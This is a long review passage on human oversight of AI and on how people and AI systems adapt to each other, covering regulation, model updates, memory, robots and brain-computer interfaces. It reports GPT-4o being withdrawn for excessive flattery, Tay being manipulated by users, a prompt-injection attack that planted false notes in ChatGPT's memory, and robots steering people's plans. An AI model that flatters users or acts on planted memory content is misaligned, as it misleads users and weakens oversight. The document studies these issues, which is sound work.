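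These duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier delayed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

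Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. A company could give its reviewers a clear display, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button, and they could still miss most of the system's mistakes. It is not yet settled whether regulators would accept that as "effective" oversight.

### Can a human reviewer legitimise a flawed system?

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, such as spotting and correcting a wrong risk score. He also argued that the requirement makes it easier for a government to adopt a faulty algorithm, because officials can point to the reviewer as a safeguard. When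 something goes wrong, the blame may fall on that reviewer instead of on the agency that bought the system or the company that built it.

Green proposed moving the burden of proof to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public could then review this case and reject it.

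His first argument has strong experimental support, but a study of real work provides evidence against it. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff who screened calls about possible child abuse in a Pennsylvania county. A technical fault had made the software display some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They had the details of the call and the family's records, so they could judge the case without relying on the score. A developer who sees only a short command has much less information to judge it by.

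Others accept much of Green's diagnosis but want to improve the reviewer's position. Sterz and colleagues' conditions for an effective overseer, such as access to information and real power to intervene, could serve as a test that many current arrangements would fail. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), starts from the possibility that overseers are incompetent or have bad incentives, and proposes institutions to check them. A person who has lost a benefit may also need a human to hear their objection, which is a reason to keep a reviewer even if they rarely catch errors in routine cases.

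These replies are stronger against the claim that human oversight can't work than against the claim about legitimacy. An agency can still adopt a bad system by promising a human reviewer and never measuring what that reviewer catches. Green's proposal would require agencies to measure this before they use the system.

Anthropic also opposes requiring a person to approve every action, arguing that this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. But it asks policymakers not to prescribe particular forms of human involvement yet, whereas Green would make an agency prove its case before going ahead. Under his standard, an agency that wanted to rely on permission prompts would have to explain why its own staff would do better than the testers who let through 86% of the dangerous commands.

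## Why do many designs stay static?

Green would require an agency to prove that its oversight works before using an algorithm. That proof covers the system and its staff at one moment, and both can later change. Most of the designs described so far do little to account for such changes. Some of the reasons for keeping designs static are good, but others are weaker or becoming outdated.

### How common are static designs?

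Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, classified 50 works by who adapts to whom:

| Who adapts | Number of works |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 23 |
| The AI adapts to the person | 8 |
| The person adapts to the AI | 12 |
| Both adapt to each other | 7 |

Only 11 of the 50 observed people and AI beyond a single episode of use.

These shares do not estimate how common static designs are across the field. Moghaddam and Alipour wanted to cover every kind of mechanism, so they stopped searching when new papers no longer added a category. A mechanism that appears in 500 papers could get as few entries as one that appears in five. The selection could also bias the count in either direction. A search for adaptive collaboration should find more adaptation than is typical, but the 50 works include benchmarks and Vaccaro's meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which were unlikely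 to show two partners adapting.

In a second review, *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024) found two-way adaptation in 69 of 82 papers. This seems to be the opposite result, but the high share mostly reflects their search, because they looked for two-way adaptation and made it a condition for including a paper.

The earliest study in their review dates from 2002 and had a person and an on-screen agent play a game of reading each other's minds. Until 2017, researchers published about one paper a year on mutual adaptation. Interest has grown since, but most of the studies took place in laboratories, and those from 2020 onwards averaged about 32 participants. Mutual adaptation is therefore an established research idea with little long-term evidence behind it. Neither review counted how often it occurs in products.

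### People as a fixed source of answers

Much of the mathematics in this field assumes that a person is a fixed source of correct answers. The clearest example is the "oracle" in active learning. The kitchen robot's guarantee also depends on people always choosing the right option, and a deferral rule goes out of date when the reviewer's accuracy changes. Only 10 of the 50 works in Moghaddam and Alipour's review modelled any uncertainty about the person, and most of those 10 relied on broad traits, self-reports or records of how often people accepted advice.

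Assuming that people's standards stay fixed is convenient because it keeps old labels valid. Developers can add this month's labels to last month's, train on all of them and measure progress on a fixed test set. If people change their standards in response to the model, the old and new labels no longer describe the same thing.

Suppose a user is sent 100 promotional emails every week and marks the most annoying fifth of those in the inbox as spam. The filter learns to block those 20, which leaves 80. The next week the user marks 16 of the 80, and then 13 of the remaining 64. After ten rounds, only about 11 emails get through. The user is comparing the emails with one another, much as the trainers of the virtual dog judged each step against what the dog had done before. But a filter that assumes a fixed standard treats every click as proof that the email was spam all along.

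A developer could let the model of the user's standard change over time, but clicks alone may not show how that standard has changed. If someone marks more emails as unwanted this week, either the emails have become worse or the user has become stricter. The developer could distinguish the two by having the filter occasionally show an email the user accepted months ago. However, this takes up the user's time, and few people want to see old advertisements again.

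The difficulty only partly explains why so few systems model the person. Moghaddam and Alipour point out that some researchers can already measure engagement, workload and reliance, while others work on when a system should ask for help. The two groups rarely connect their work. This part of the problem comes from how researchers divide the field, and better mathematics alone would not solve it.

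### Catastrophic forgetting

Even if people's answers were always right, training on them could damage a model. A neural network uses the same weights for many tasks, so learning one task can make it worse at another. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums that involved adding 1, then on sums that involved adding 2. After one round of training on the new sums, the network could no longer answer the old ones correctly.

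For example, suppose a simplified spam filter adds up points and blocks any email that scores above zero. The word "invoice" counts for −2 and a foreign address for 0, so invoices get through. Then criminals start sending fake invoices from foreign addresses, which also score −2. Engineers retrain the filter on the fakes alone until those emails score +3.

Every fake has both features, so training raises both equally, by 2.5 points. "Invoice" now counts for +0.5, and the filter starts to block genuine invoices from domestic suppliers. Keeping "invoice" at −2 and raising the foreign address to +5 would have caught the fakes without this mistake. But the new batch contained no genuine invoices, so nothing in the training favoured that solution.

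Engineers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into each new batch, though this means keeping people's old emails. They can also penalise changes to the weights that earlier tasks depend on most. Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2017, with the loss

loss = error on the new task + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ,old is its value before retraining, Fᵢ estimates how much the earlier task depends on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the spam example, if F had been high for "invoice", retraining would mostly have changed the weight for the foreign address.

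Neither method guarantees that the model keeps every old ability, so developers have to test it again after each update. When a company has one model for all its customers, one round of testing covers everyone, but if it retrained a separate model for each of a million customers, it would have a million models to test. Forgetting is therefore a technical reason for caution about all retraining, especially retraining for individual users.

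### Microsoft's Tay and hostile users

Testing before release also gives limited protection if the public can change the system afterwards. On 23 March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot that was supposed to learn from its conversations. Users soon got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked a vulnerability that a group of users exploited in a coordinated attack.

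Tay is a poor test of letting systems learn from users, though it became the standard warning against doing so. Some of its worst messages came from a function that repeated whatever a user typed after "repeat after me", which requires no learning. Microsoft did not publish a detailed account of how Tay learned, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the failure came from learning rather than repetition.

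Suppose 1,000 ordinary users each press the spam button once a week, and 20 hostile users each press it 100 times a week to block a rival company's emails. The hostile users make up 2% of users but supply two-thirds of the labels. Counting only one click per account would reduce their share to 2%, but they could raise it again by opening more accounts.

If the filter learned from each user separately, attackers could mostly corrupt only their own filters. But one person's report of a new scam would no longer protect anyone else. Designers have to choose between sharing what people teach the system and limiting the harm any one person can do.

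Feedback can cause problems even when users aren't hostile. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days because the update had made it excessively flattering. OpenAI said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed. The company could reverse the update because it still had the previous version. A system that learns continuously has no earlier version to return to unless its developers regularly save one.

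### Menus that keep changing

Adaptation can also slow people down when the learning works as intended. *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* (Findlater and McGrenere, 2004) tested three drop-down menus, each with room for four shortcuts at the top. The static menu always showed the four items the task required most often. The adaptive menu could change its shortcuts after every selection, based on which items the person had used often or recently. The adaptable menu let people choose their own shortcuts.

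The 27 participants made the same 200 selections twice with each kind of menu. The sequence came from an office assistant's real use of Microsoft Word, with the labels disguised so that "File, New" might become "Cities, Paris". In the second round, participants took 8% longer with the adaptive menu than with the static one. They took 4% longer on average with the adaptable menu, but the 22 who had customised it sensibly were about as fast as with the static menu. These times exclude the customising, which took more than two minutes on average.

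The researchers knew every selection in advance and chose the static menu's shortcuts to match, an advantage real menus lack. In the first round, the adaptable menu had no shortcuts yet, so it worked like an ordinary menu, and people took about 16% longer with it than with the adaptive menu. This comparison favors the adaptive menu, which started with the ideal shortcuts, but it suggests that adaptive menus might still be faster than the fixed menus people actually use.

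The static menu was the fastest on average, but only four participants preferred it. Fifteen preferred the adaptable menu and eight the adaptive one. The experiment supports giving people control over changes more than it supports preventing change.

Later research suggests that a changing interface can help if the familiar parts stay where they are. In *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces*, Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues (2006) copied useful buttons to an extra toolbar and left the originals in place. Their eight participants, all experienced users, worked significantly faster with this toolbar than with a fixed interface. A version that moved buttons, displacing their neighbours, brought a smaller gain that was not quite statistically significant. Both versions worked better when the program predicted the next button correctly 70% of the time rather than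 30%.

Gajos and colleagues also suspected that Findlater and McGrenere's menus had changed too fast. An earlier menu of the same type, which changed only once per session, had improved people's performance. Mitchell and Shneiderman's *Dynamic versus static menus* (1989) tested a menu that kept moving the most frequently used items to the top. Gajos and colleagues report that people did worse with it, felt disoriented and strongly preferred alphabetical menus. Designers can respond to these results by changing systems less often and more predictably, without making them static.

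### How a better model can make a worse team

People can at least see that a menu has changed, but when a developer updates a model, its mistakes can move to different cases without any visible sign. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied the harm this can do to people who have learned where the old model fails.

Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 cases. Its user knows which 20 it gets wrong and handles those alone, getting 14 right. The team gets 80 + 14 = 94 cases right.

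The developer then releases an update that is right on 88 cases. It solves 14 of the 20 cases that the old model got wrong, but it fails on 6 of the 80 that the user trusts. The user still accepts its answers on those 80, of which 74 are now right, and still handles the other 20 themselves, solving 14. The team now gets 88 cases right, 6 fewer than before, even though the model gets 8 more right.

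Once the user has learned where the new model fails, the team should do better than it did originally. The new model gets 12 cases wrong. If the user can still correct 70% of its mistakes, they fix 8.4 on average, and the team's score rises to 96.4.

The update may take a long time to produce a net benefit. Suppose the user handles 50 cases a day and needs 1,000 cases to relearn the model's faults, with no improvement until then. In those 20 working days, the team makes 60 more mistakes than it would have made with the old model. Afterwards it gets 2.4 more answers right per 100 cases than it did with the old model, so it needs another 2,500 cases, or 50 working days, to offset those mistakes. If the developer releases a similar update every three months, each one may arrive before the team has offset the extra mistakes from the last. Real users would probably relearn gradually, which would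 reduce the number of extra mistakes, but those who never find out which answers were wrong might not relearn at all.

Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible if it stays right where the old model was right. One way to measure this is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right, which is 74 out of 80, or 92.5%, in this example. To improve compatibility, they added a penalty for new mistakes to the training objective. In simplified form, the objective is

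loss = all errors + λ × errors on cases the old model got right

Suppose the developer could instead release a more cautious update, which is right on 86 cases and makes only one new mistake. With λ set to 1, the original update has a loss of 12 + 6 = 18, and the cautious one has a loss of 14 + 1 = 15. Training would therefore favour the cautious update:

| | Model alone | Team before relearning | Team after relearning |
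|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80 | – | 94 |
| Original update | 88 | 88 | 96.4 |
| Cautious update | 86 | 93 | 95.8 |

The cautious update gives up 0.6 correct answers per 100 in the long run but avoids most of the temporary loss. The better choice depends on how long the developer keeps the version in use and how fast its users relearn.

The examples here are invented, but Bansal and colleagues found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. The penalty let developers trade some accuracy for compatibility. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adjusted the penalty to each user, since people rely on a model for different kinds of cases. One test used census categories such as "husband" and "unmarried" in place of individual users. The best version improved the trade-off by about 4% for some categories and 60% for another.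 Because no real person had to adapt to an update, the test measured the models' performance but not how people would respond.

Updates can cause problems for users partly because ordinary training ignores which answers people have come to trust. The way developers release software also contributes. They could tell users which kinds of cases the updated system now gets wrong, as they already tell them about new features.

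### What long studies cost

Researchers can't observe months of adaptation in a 15-minute experiment. If they pay participants $12 an hour, a single 15-minute session with 100 people costs $300, while one hour a week for 12 weeks costs $14,400. If 5% of participants drop out each week, about 54% remain after 12 weeks, so the researchers would have to recruit about 185 people to finish with 100. Those who stay may also be the ones who like the system best.

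Mutual adaptation makes the statistics harder too. In a static experiment, everyone uses the same model, so researchers can compare how people respond to the same mistakes. When each person trains their own version, 100 people produce 100 different systems. If one person and their model do well, the cause may be the person's skill, the model's adaptation or a lucky early correction.

Moghaddam and Alipour propose that a benchmark for such systems should follow the same partners over repeated episodes, compare the team in each episode with whichever partner does better alone, and track how people's reliance changes over time. No standard test does this yet, so researchers can show progress much more easily with a score for a fixed model than with one for a changing partnership.

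These costs explain the lack of evidence better than the lack of products. A company whose customers use its software daily already has months of records of their behaviour. Anthropic, for example, could compare new and experienced users of its coding agent. But such records belong to the company, and they rarely show whether the customer understood what the system had done. Outside researchers therefore face institutional obstacles in budgets, access and what counts as a publishable result.

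### Change-control rules for medical devices

Regulators also have a reason to prefer a fixed system, because a trial shows that one version of a device is safe, and a later version may behave differently. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires manufacturers to submit a new application to significantly modify an approved device, according to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*. Applying every week would be impractical for a manufacturer that wanted its software to learn weekly.

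The FDA now offers a way around this, called a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The manufacturer describes future changes in its original application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, it can make those changes without applying again. The agency published final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and a current version in August 2025. According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should contain:

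- the changes that the manufacturer intends to make
- the methods for developing, validating and introducing them
- an assessment of their effects

For example, the maker of software that reads mammograms might plan to retrain it twice a year on images from new scanners. The plan could require each new version to find at least 90% of the cancers in a fixed set of test images and wrongly flag no more than 8% of the healthy cases. If a new version failed, the hospital would keep the old one. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) suggests that the plans may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve. The guidance also allows changes that the software makes automatically.

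This removes much of the formal barrier to updates, but it doesn't suit every kind of adaptation. A manufacturer has to know in advance what will change, and a modification outside the plan can still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). People who adapt to a system often discover new uses for it or realise they had been asking for the wrong thing. The person who learned to distinguish a shop's advertisements from its receipts could not have written that change into a plan beforehand.

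A test of the software alone could also miss the harm in the update example. The new model was right on 88 cases instead of 80, so it would pass any test that only required higher accuracy, even though the team's score fell from 94 to 88. Manufacturers could catch this by testing for compatibility or by trying the update with experienced users. Either would make a plan more expensive but measure something closer to what happens in a hospital.

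### "Substantial modification" in the EU

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. Its definition of an AI system includes systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so the Act does not forbid continued learning. But a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements, or if it changes the system's intended purpose.

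If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider specified in the original assessment and documentation do not count as substantial. A hiring tool could therefore update its scores each month within documented limits, but those limits would not cover a change to ranking current employees for promotion.

Under the rule, an organisation that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system also takes on the provider's duties. A hospital that retrained a system on its own patients' data might have to carry out assessments without the necessary staff or access to the original data. The hospital therefore has a good reason to leave the system unchanged, even if retraining would improve it for its patients.

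Organisations still don't know exactly which changes to an AI system count as substantial modifications under the EU AI Act. Article 96 requires the European Commission to publish guidelines on this, but in June 2026 the Brussels think tank CERRE reported in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that the Commission was still developing them. This uncertainty may discourage updates more than a strict but clear rule would.

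Neither set of rules can explain most static designs. The FDA's plans apply only to medical devices, and the EU's duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest. Developers of spam filters, office software and coding tools did not need either regulator's approval when they decided what their systems could learn.

### Memory without retraining

Since 2024, developers of chat assistants have found a way to adapt to individual users that avoids much of the technical difficulty. They leave the model's weights alone and give the assistant a memory. It usually works in three steps:

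1. The program saves short notes about the user, such as "prefers metric units", or keeps earlier conversations.
2. When the user writes again, it looks for notes or passages that seem relevant.
3. It adds these to the new prompt, and the unchanged model responds to all of it together.

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024. In April 2025, it extended the feature from saved notes to a user's earlier conversations, and Anthropic and Google added similar features to their assistants during 2025. An assistant can also learn from users' edits, as in a 2024 system by Ge Gao and colleagues, cited by Moghaddam and Alipour, that infers preferences from them. If someone keeps deleting exclamation marks from drafts, such a system can record that they prefer a plainer style and apply that to the next similar draft.

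Memory largely avoids catastrophic forgetting, because a note about units can't overwrite the model's ability to write French. It also makes mistakes easier to reverse, since a user can delete a wrong note, while removing the influence of one example from billions of weights is hard. Microsoft Office 2000 let users turn off or reset its adaptive menus, but they couldn't see what the program had recorded about them. Most assistants now let people read and delete saved notes, although it is harder to find out which old conversation influenced a particular answer.

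Hostile input remains a problem. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that text from an untrusted source could plant false notes in ChatGPT's memory, where they would affect later conversations. Unlike the attacks on Tay, which affected a chatbot that everyone could see, this attack reached only the user whose memory it changed, but that user might not notice for months.

### Frequent updates and pinned versions

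Deployed models also change more often than the word "static" suggests. In 2025 and 2026, the large developers released new models several times a year, and many users of their chat assistants moved to the new version automatically. These users experience the change as they would the updates in Bansal's example. Someone who had learned to check GPT-5.6 Sol by reading its reasoning, for instance, would find less evidence in the shorter reasoning that GPT-6 Astra often writes.

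Users sometimes object strongly to losing a familiar model, even when its replacement is more capable. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, then restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days after users protested. Many of the protesters missed the older model's tone, so the episode is not good evidence that people had learned where GPT-4o made mistakes.

Businesses that build software on these models can often choose a dated version and keep it until the developer retires it. They test their instructions and checks against that version, and can put off relearning how a model behaves until they have time. These businesses want the model to stay static, at least for a while, so not every fixed system is a failure to adapt.

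With each release, the developer decides what to change for millions of people at once and each user then adjusts, so even frequent releases are not mutual adaptation. Training on users' behaviour gives them some influence over the next release, but an individual can't expect it to include their own correction.

### Which obstacles are weakening?

Memory and frequent updates have weakened the technical reasons for keeping designs static more than the institutional ones. Developers can now personalise an assistant without retraining it, save versions and reverse a bad change. The risks of forgetting and hostile input still justify caution when developers retrain a shared model, but no longer justify treating every user alike. The results on changing menus support making changes slow, visible and controllable by users, and developers can design assistants that way.

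The institutional obstacles have changed less. Change-control plans cover updates that manufacturers can foresee, but regulators have no comparable procedure for habits that a person and a system develop together. Moghaddam and Alipour found that even researchers who propose adaptive systems rarely specify how to validate an update, deploy it and withdraw it if it goes wrong, which an approval body would need to know. Outside researchers still lack affordable ways to follow people for months, although a few long-term projects have done so.

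Designs are only partly moving away from the assumption that the person is a fixed source. An assistant with memory can record that someone wants shorter answers or has changed jobs. To support oversight, it would also need to record where that person trusts it too much. This is difficult because the assistant usually doesn't know an answer is wrong when it gives it, or it could correct it. But many mistakes show up later, when a program fails a test or the user complains. The assistant could then use the same memory that stores preferences to note that the user accepted the wrong answer, and suggest a check the next time a similar case comes up.

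## What has worked when people and machines adapt to each other?

An assistant that tracks where its user trusts it too much needs a model of how that user responds to it. Roboticists have had a simple model of this kind for about ten years. It covers only whether a person will drop their own plan for the machine's, but it allows both the person and the machine to change during a task.

### Estimating how readily a person switches plans

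*Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation* (Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues) uses the example of a person and a robot carrying a table out of a room. The job goes better if they turn the table so that the robot faces the door, because its sensor can then detect the exit. The person doesn't know this and may start turning the table the other way. If the robot always gives in, the pair will use the worse plan, but if it never does, the person may stop trusting it.

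The bounded-memory adaptation model describes a person with a single number, α (alpha), called adaptability. A person who sees the robot following a different plan switches to it at the next step with probability α, and otherwise keeps to their own plan. The memory is "bounded" because the model assumes people judge the robot's plan only from its last few moves.

The robot can't observe α, so it estimates it from the person's behaviour. Suppose α is equally likely to be 0.1, for a stubborn person, or 0.9, for a flexible one. At each step, the stubborn person refuses to switch with probability 0.9 and the flexible one with probability 0.1. After two refusals, Bayes' rule gives

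P(α = 0.1) = (0.5 × 0.9²) / (0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1²) = 0.405 / 0.410 ≈ 0.99

The person is now about 99% likely to be stubborn, so the robot should yield. If the person had refused once and then switched, the two observations would have cancelled out and left the estimate at 50%.

The length of the robot's memory mattered in practice. In a pilot study with 30 people, the robot considered only the previous step. Sometimes the person and the robot changed plans at the same moment. When the person then went back to their first plan, it happened to match the robot's last move, and the program wrongly counted this as flexibility. This occurred in 23% of cases, and some participants were very dissatisfied. The researchers used a three-step memory in the main experiment.

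### Carrying a table and clearing one

For the experiment, they recruited people online to turn a simulated table by clicking buttons, and analysed results from 69 of them. They tilted the table slightly at the start to make the worse plan look quicker, and kept only participants who preferred that plan. One group worked with the adaptive robot and another with a robot that always kept to its own plan. A third used "cross-training", in which the person and the robot swap roles so the robot can learn the person's preferences.

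With the adaptive robot, 13 of 23 people (57%) ended up using the better plan, compared with 6 of 23 (26%) after cross-training. When the robot always stuck to that plan, everyone switched to it, because the table would not move otherwise. But people trusted that robot less than the adaptive one. Ratings of trust and teamwork were no worse for the adaptive robot than after cross-training.

*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) then tested the model on a real robotic arm. The 51 participants used a joystick to make the arm clear two bottles off a table. The arm could move regardless of the joystick, so a program rewarded only for picking the better bottle first would never have responded to the user. The researchers therefore gave the program 11 points for the better bottle and 10 for the other, and deducted 0.32 points for each step at which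 it and the user were aiming for different bottles.

A rough calculation shows when it was worth insisting. A disagreement that lasts until the person gives way takes 1/α steps on average. When α is 0.9, that is about 1.1 steps and loses 0.36 points, less than the one point gained from the better bottle. When α is 0.1, it is 10 steps and loses 3.2 points, so the arm should follow the person. Insisting and following score the same when α is 0.32.

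In the last of three rounds, 9 of the 16 people with the adaptive arm chose the bottle it favoured. Only 2 of the 17 people whose arm followed their preference ever changed bottles. People trusted the adaptive arm more than one that always ignored their choice, and their trust in it did not differ significantly from trust in the arm that followed them.

### Who is steering?

In both experiments, the robot also steered the person. It learned how easily they would change plans, but it never reconsidered which plan was better. In the bottle study, one plan was better only because the researchers asked each participant which bottle they wanted first and then assigned the higher reward to the other. A real user might have a good reason for their choice, such as a leaking bottle that the robot's camera had missed. They could get their way only by persisting, which the model would treat as low adaptability,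 and it would learn nothing about the leak.

Persistence didn't always work either. In simulations, users who never gave way sometimes still ended up at the robot's preferred bottle. They had begun by moving straight ahead, and by the time the program inferred that they would not switch, the arm was already close to that bottle and continued towards it.

People could also adapt to the table-carrying robot without understanding it. Several of those who switched explained its behaviour by guessing that there was no room to turn the other way or that it couldn't move backwards, but the real reason was the position of its sensor. *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* defines co-adaptation as two or more parties concurrently changing their "behavior and/or mental models" as they work together. The table experiment succeeded by that definition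 because a change in behaviour is enough, but an overseer also needs their mental model to become more accurate.

Adding speech made the steering more effective. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017), everyone switched to the robot's plan when the robot could give commands such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise", compared with 60% when it could only move the table. Trust was similar in both groups. The sentence "I think I know the best way of doing the task" gave more of a reason than a command did, but it was much less effective because many participants doubted that it was true.

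Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe robots of this kind as "equal partners" that pursue their own objective, and mention one that may fail on purpose to teach a person something. This makes sense when the robot has information the person lacks. It also means the person's α measures how easily the robot can influence them.

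### Experts and a classifier that exchange feedback

Reciprocal human-machine learning is meant to increase the knowledge of both the person and the machine. Dov Te'eni and colleagues developed the approach for sorting text messages and present it in *Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning* (2023), published in *Management Science*. Their software, Fusion, pairs an expert with a classifier. The two repeatedly exchange feedback about how to classify messages, and each revises its representation of the categories. For example, an expert might label a forum post as a serious hacking threat when the classifier does not. The expert can then correct the classifier, or reread the post and decide that it was only an amateur's boast.

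Te'eni's team built Fusion through two case studies of online forums, one about drug trafficking and the other about hacker attacks. They then ran two experiments that tracked how people and the machine learned over eight cycles. In an earlier account of the same system, *The Design of Reciprocal Learning between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, experts clearly improved the classifier's performance over time.

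The experts' gains are clearer in a later study, *Human–AI Enhancement of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Cohen, Te'eni and colleagues, 2025). Two cybersecurity experts used the method to classify 6,651 messages from a hackers' forum. Detection became more accurate, and the experts improved their concept maps, which are diagrams of the ideas they used to recognise a threat. The maps came to describe the capabilities, intentions and behaviour that distinguish professional hackers from amateurs.

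This is closer to oversight than the table experiments are, because the experts developed a better account of what they were looking for and could use it to correct the classifier. But they would probably have learned something about hackers just by reading thousands of their messages. To show that the exchange with the classifier improved the experts' account, researchers would need a second group of experts who read the same messages alone or with a classifier that never changed.

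When a person and a machine learn from each other, their accuracy is also hard to measure. Suppose an expert and a classifier agree on 70 of 100 messages in the first cycle and 90 in the last. The classifier may have learned from the expert, or the expert may have picked up some of the classifier's mistakes. Either would raise agreement, so someone outside the pair has to check a sample of the messages.

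### Brain-computer interfaces

Some of the longest studies of mutual adaptation involve brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into commands. In one common type, electrodes on the scalp record an electroencephalogram (EEG) while the user imagines moving, for example, both hands or both feet. A classifier called a decoder learns from examples of the user's EEG to tell the two patterns apart, and the user needs its feedback to discover which way of imagining a movement gives a clear signal.

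Early brain-computer interfaces had simple decoders and left most of the learning to their users, often through long training. Researchers later concentrated on improving the decoders. In *The Cybathlon BCI race*, Perdikis, Tonin and colleagues (2018) argued that the field had focused too much on decoders and that users' learning deserved equal attention.

Two men with tetraplegia trained for the 2016 Cybathlon, a competition for disabled people who use assistive technology. In its brain-computer race, each competitor, or "pilot", controls a running figure in a video game. The pilot has to send one of three commands on the coloured sections and none on the white ones. A perfect run takes 54 seconds, a run with no commands takes 162, and a run with continuous mistakes takes 240.

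The pilots trained at home for several months, with a target of two sessions a week. The researchers recalibrated the decoder only twice for each pilot. The table compares the first four racing sessions with the last four, which included the competition:

| | Pilot 1, first | Pilot 1, last | Pilot 2, first | Pilot 2, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average race time | 139 s | 117 s | 146 s | 118 s |
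| Command accuracy | 54% | 94% | 82% | 97% |
| Sections crossed without a false command | 19% | 29% | 34% | 31% |

Both pilots became much faster, though they still sent false commands on about seven in ten sections. In the qualifying round, Pilot 1 set the competition record of 90 seconds. In the final, he briefly lost control and came fourth in 190 seconds, which was slower than if he had sent no commands. Pilot 2 won the gold medal in 125 seconds.

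Race times alone don't show whether the user or the decoder improved. Perdikis and colleagues therefore also measured how distinct the pilots' brain signals were for imagined hand and foot movements, using the Fisher score. In its usual form, this is

Fisher score = (difference between the two averages)² / (sum of the two variances)

Suppose the strength of a signal averages 10 when a pilot imagines moving his hands and 12 when he imagines moving his feet, with a variance of 4 in each case. The score is 2² / (4 + 4) = 0.5. If practice raises the second average to 14, the score becomes 4² / (4 + 4) = 2. The score increased significantly for both pilots. The researchers calculated it from the brain signals themselves, so recalibrating the decoder could not raise it directly.

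This is good evidence that the pilots learned, but it leaves open how much the training method contributed. Perdikis and colleagues call the study observational and uncontrolled, because preparing for a competition ruled out a comparison group. They also refined how the pilots' signals controlled the game, which could have reduced race times by itself.

### How often should the decoder change?

Recalibrating the decoder infrequently could help users by giving them a stable system to learn. If the decoder changes overnight, a pilot who has learned what makes the figure jump may have to start again, much as people have to relearn where a model fails after it is updated.

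*Neural correlates of user learning during long-term BCI training for the Cybathlon* (Tortora, Beraldo and colleagues, 2022) shows how long such a skill can last. The study followed one pilot, a Paralympic swimmer with an inherited nerve disease, through eight months of training. He won gold medals at Cybathlon events in 2019 and 2020. The team recalibrated his decoder four times in the first two months, then left it unchanged for more than a year, including almost a year when he didn't use a brain-computer interface. When he returned, he began racing with the old decoder, and the team made its final adjustments the following month.

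The operators recalibrated only if at least two of these conditions held:

- the pilot's most useful signals had moved to a different part of the scalp or a different frequency
- the decoder's accuracy had fallen below 75%
- the pilot reported difficulty controlling it

They also kept the previous decoder's signals where they could. The rule let the machine adapt to lasting changes in the pilot without reacting to every bad day, and it gave his judgement some weight in the decision.

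Another team had less success with a decoder that updated itself continually. *Long-Term BCI Training of a Tetraplegic User* (Benaroch, Sadatnejad and colleagues, 2021) describes 20 sessions over three months in preparation for the 2019 event. Accuracy improved by about 30% in exercises where the computer told the pilot what to imagine and when, but he did not get better at the racing game. His signals had come to resemble the examples used to train the decoder, but had not become more distinct from one another.

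The constant updates may not be to blame, because the two teams also used different mental tasks and training schedules, and each had only one pilot. The result does show that a pair can improve on its training exercise without improving at the job, so the researchers would have reported a success if they had tested only the exercises.

People and machines can also adapt in turns. *Robot Learning with Sparsity and Scarcity* (2025) describes a cycle in which a program trains a classifier on a person's body signals for "open" and "close". The person then practises making signals that the classifier can separate, and the program retrains the classifier on the clearer signals. Researchers can measure performance between the stages to see which one helped.

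### Playing together repeatedly

Repeated interaction is easier to study in games. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) paired people with a learning algorithm in games where both players could gain by cooperating but were tempted to exploit each other. The algorithm changed its strategy according to how its partner played. When the players could also exchange short messages, people and the algorithm cooperated about as often as pairs of people did. Without messages, cooperation was much less common. The players therefore needed a way to make their intentions clear, in addition to adapting to each other's moves.

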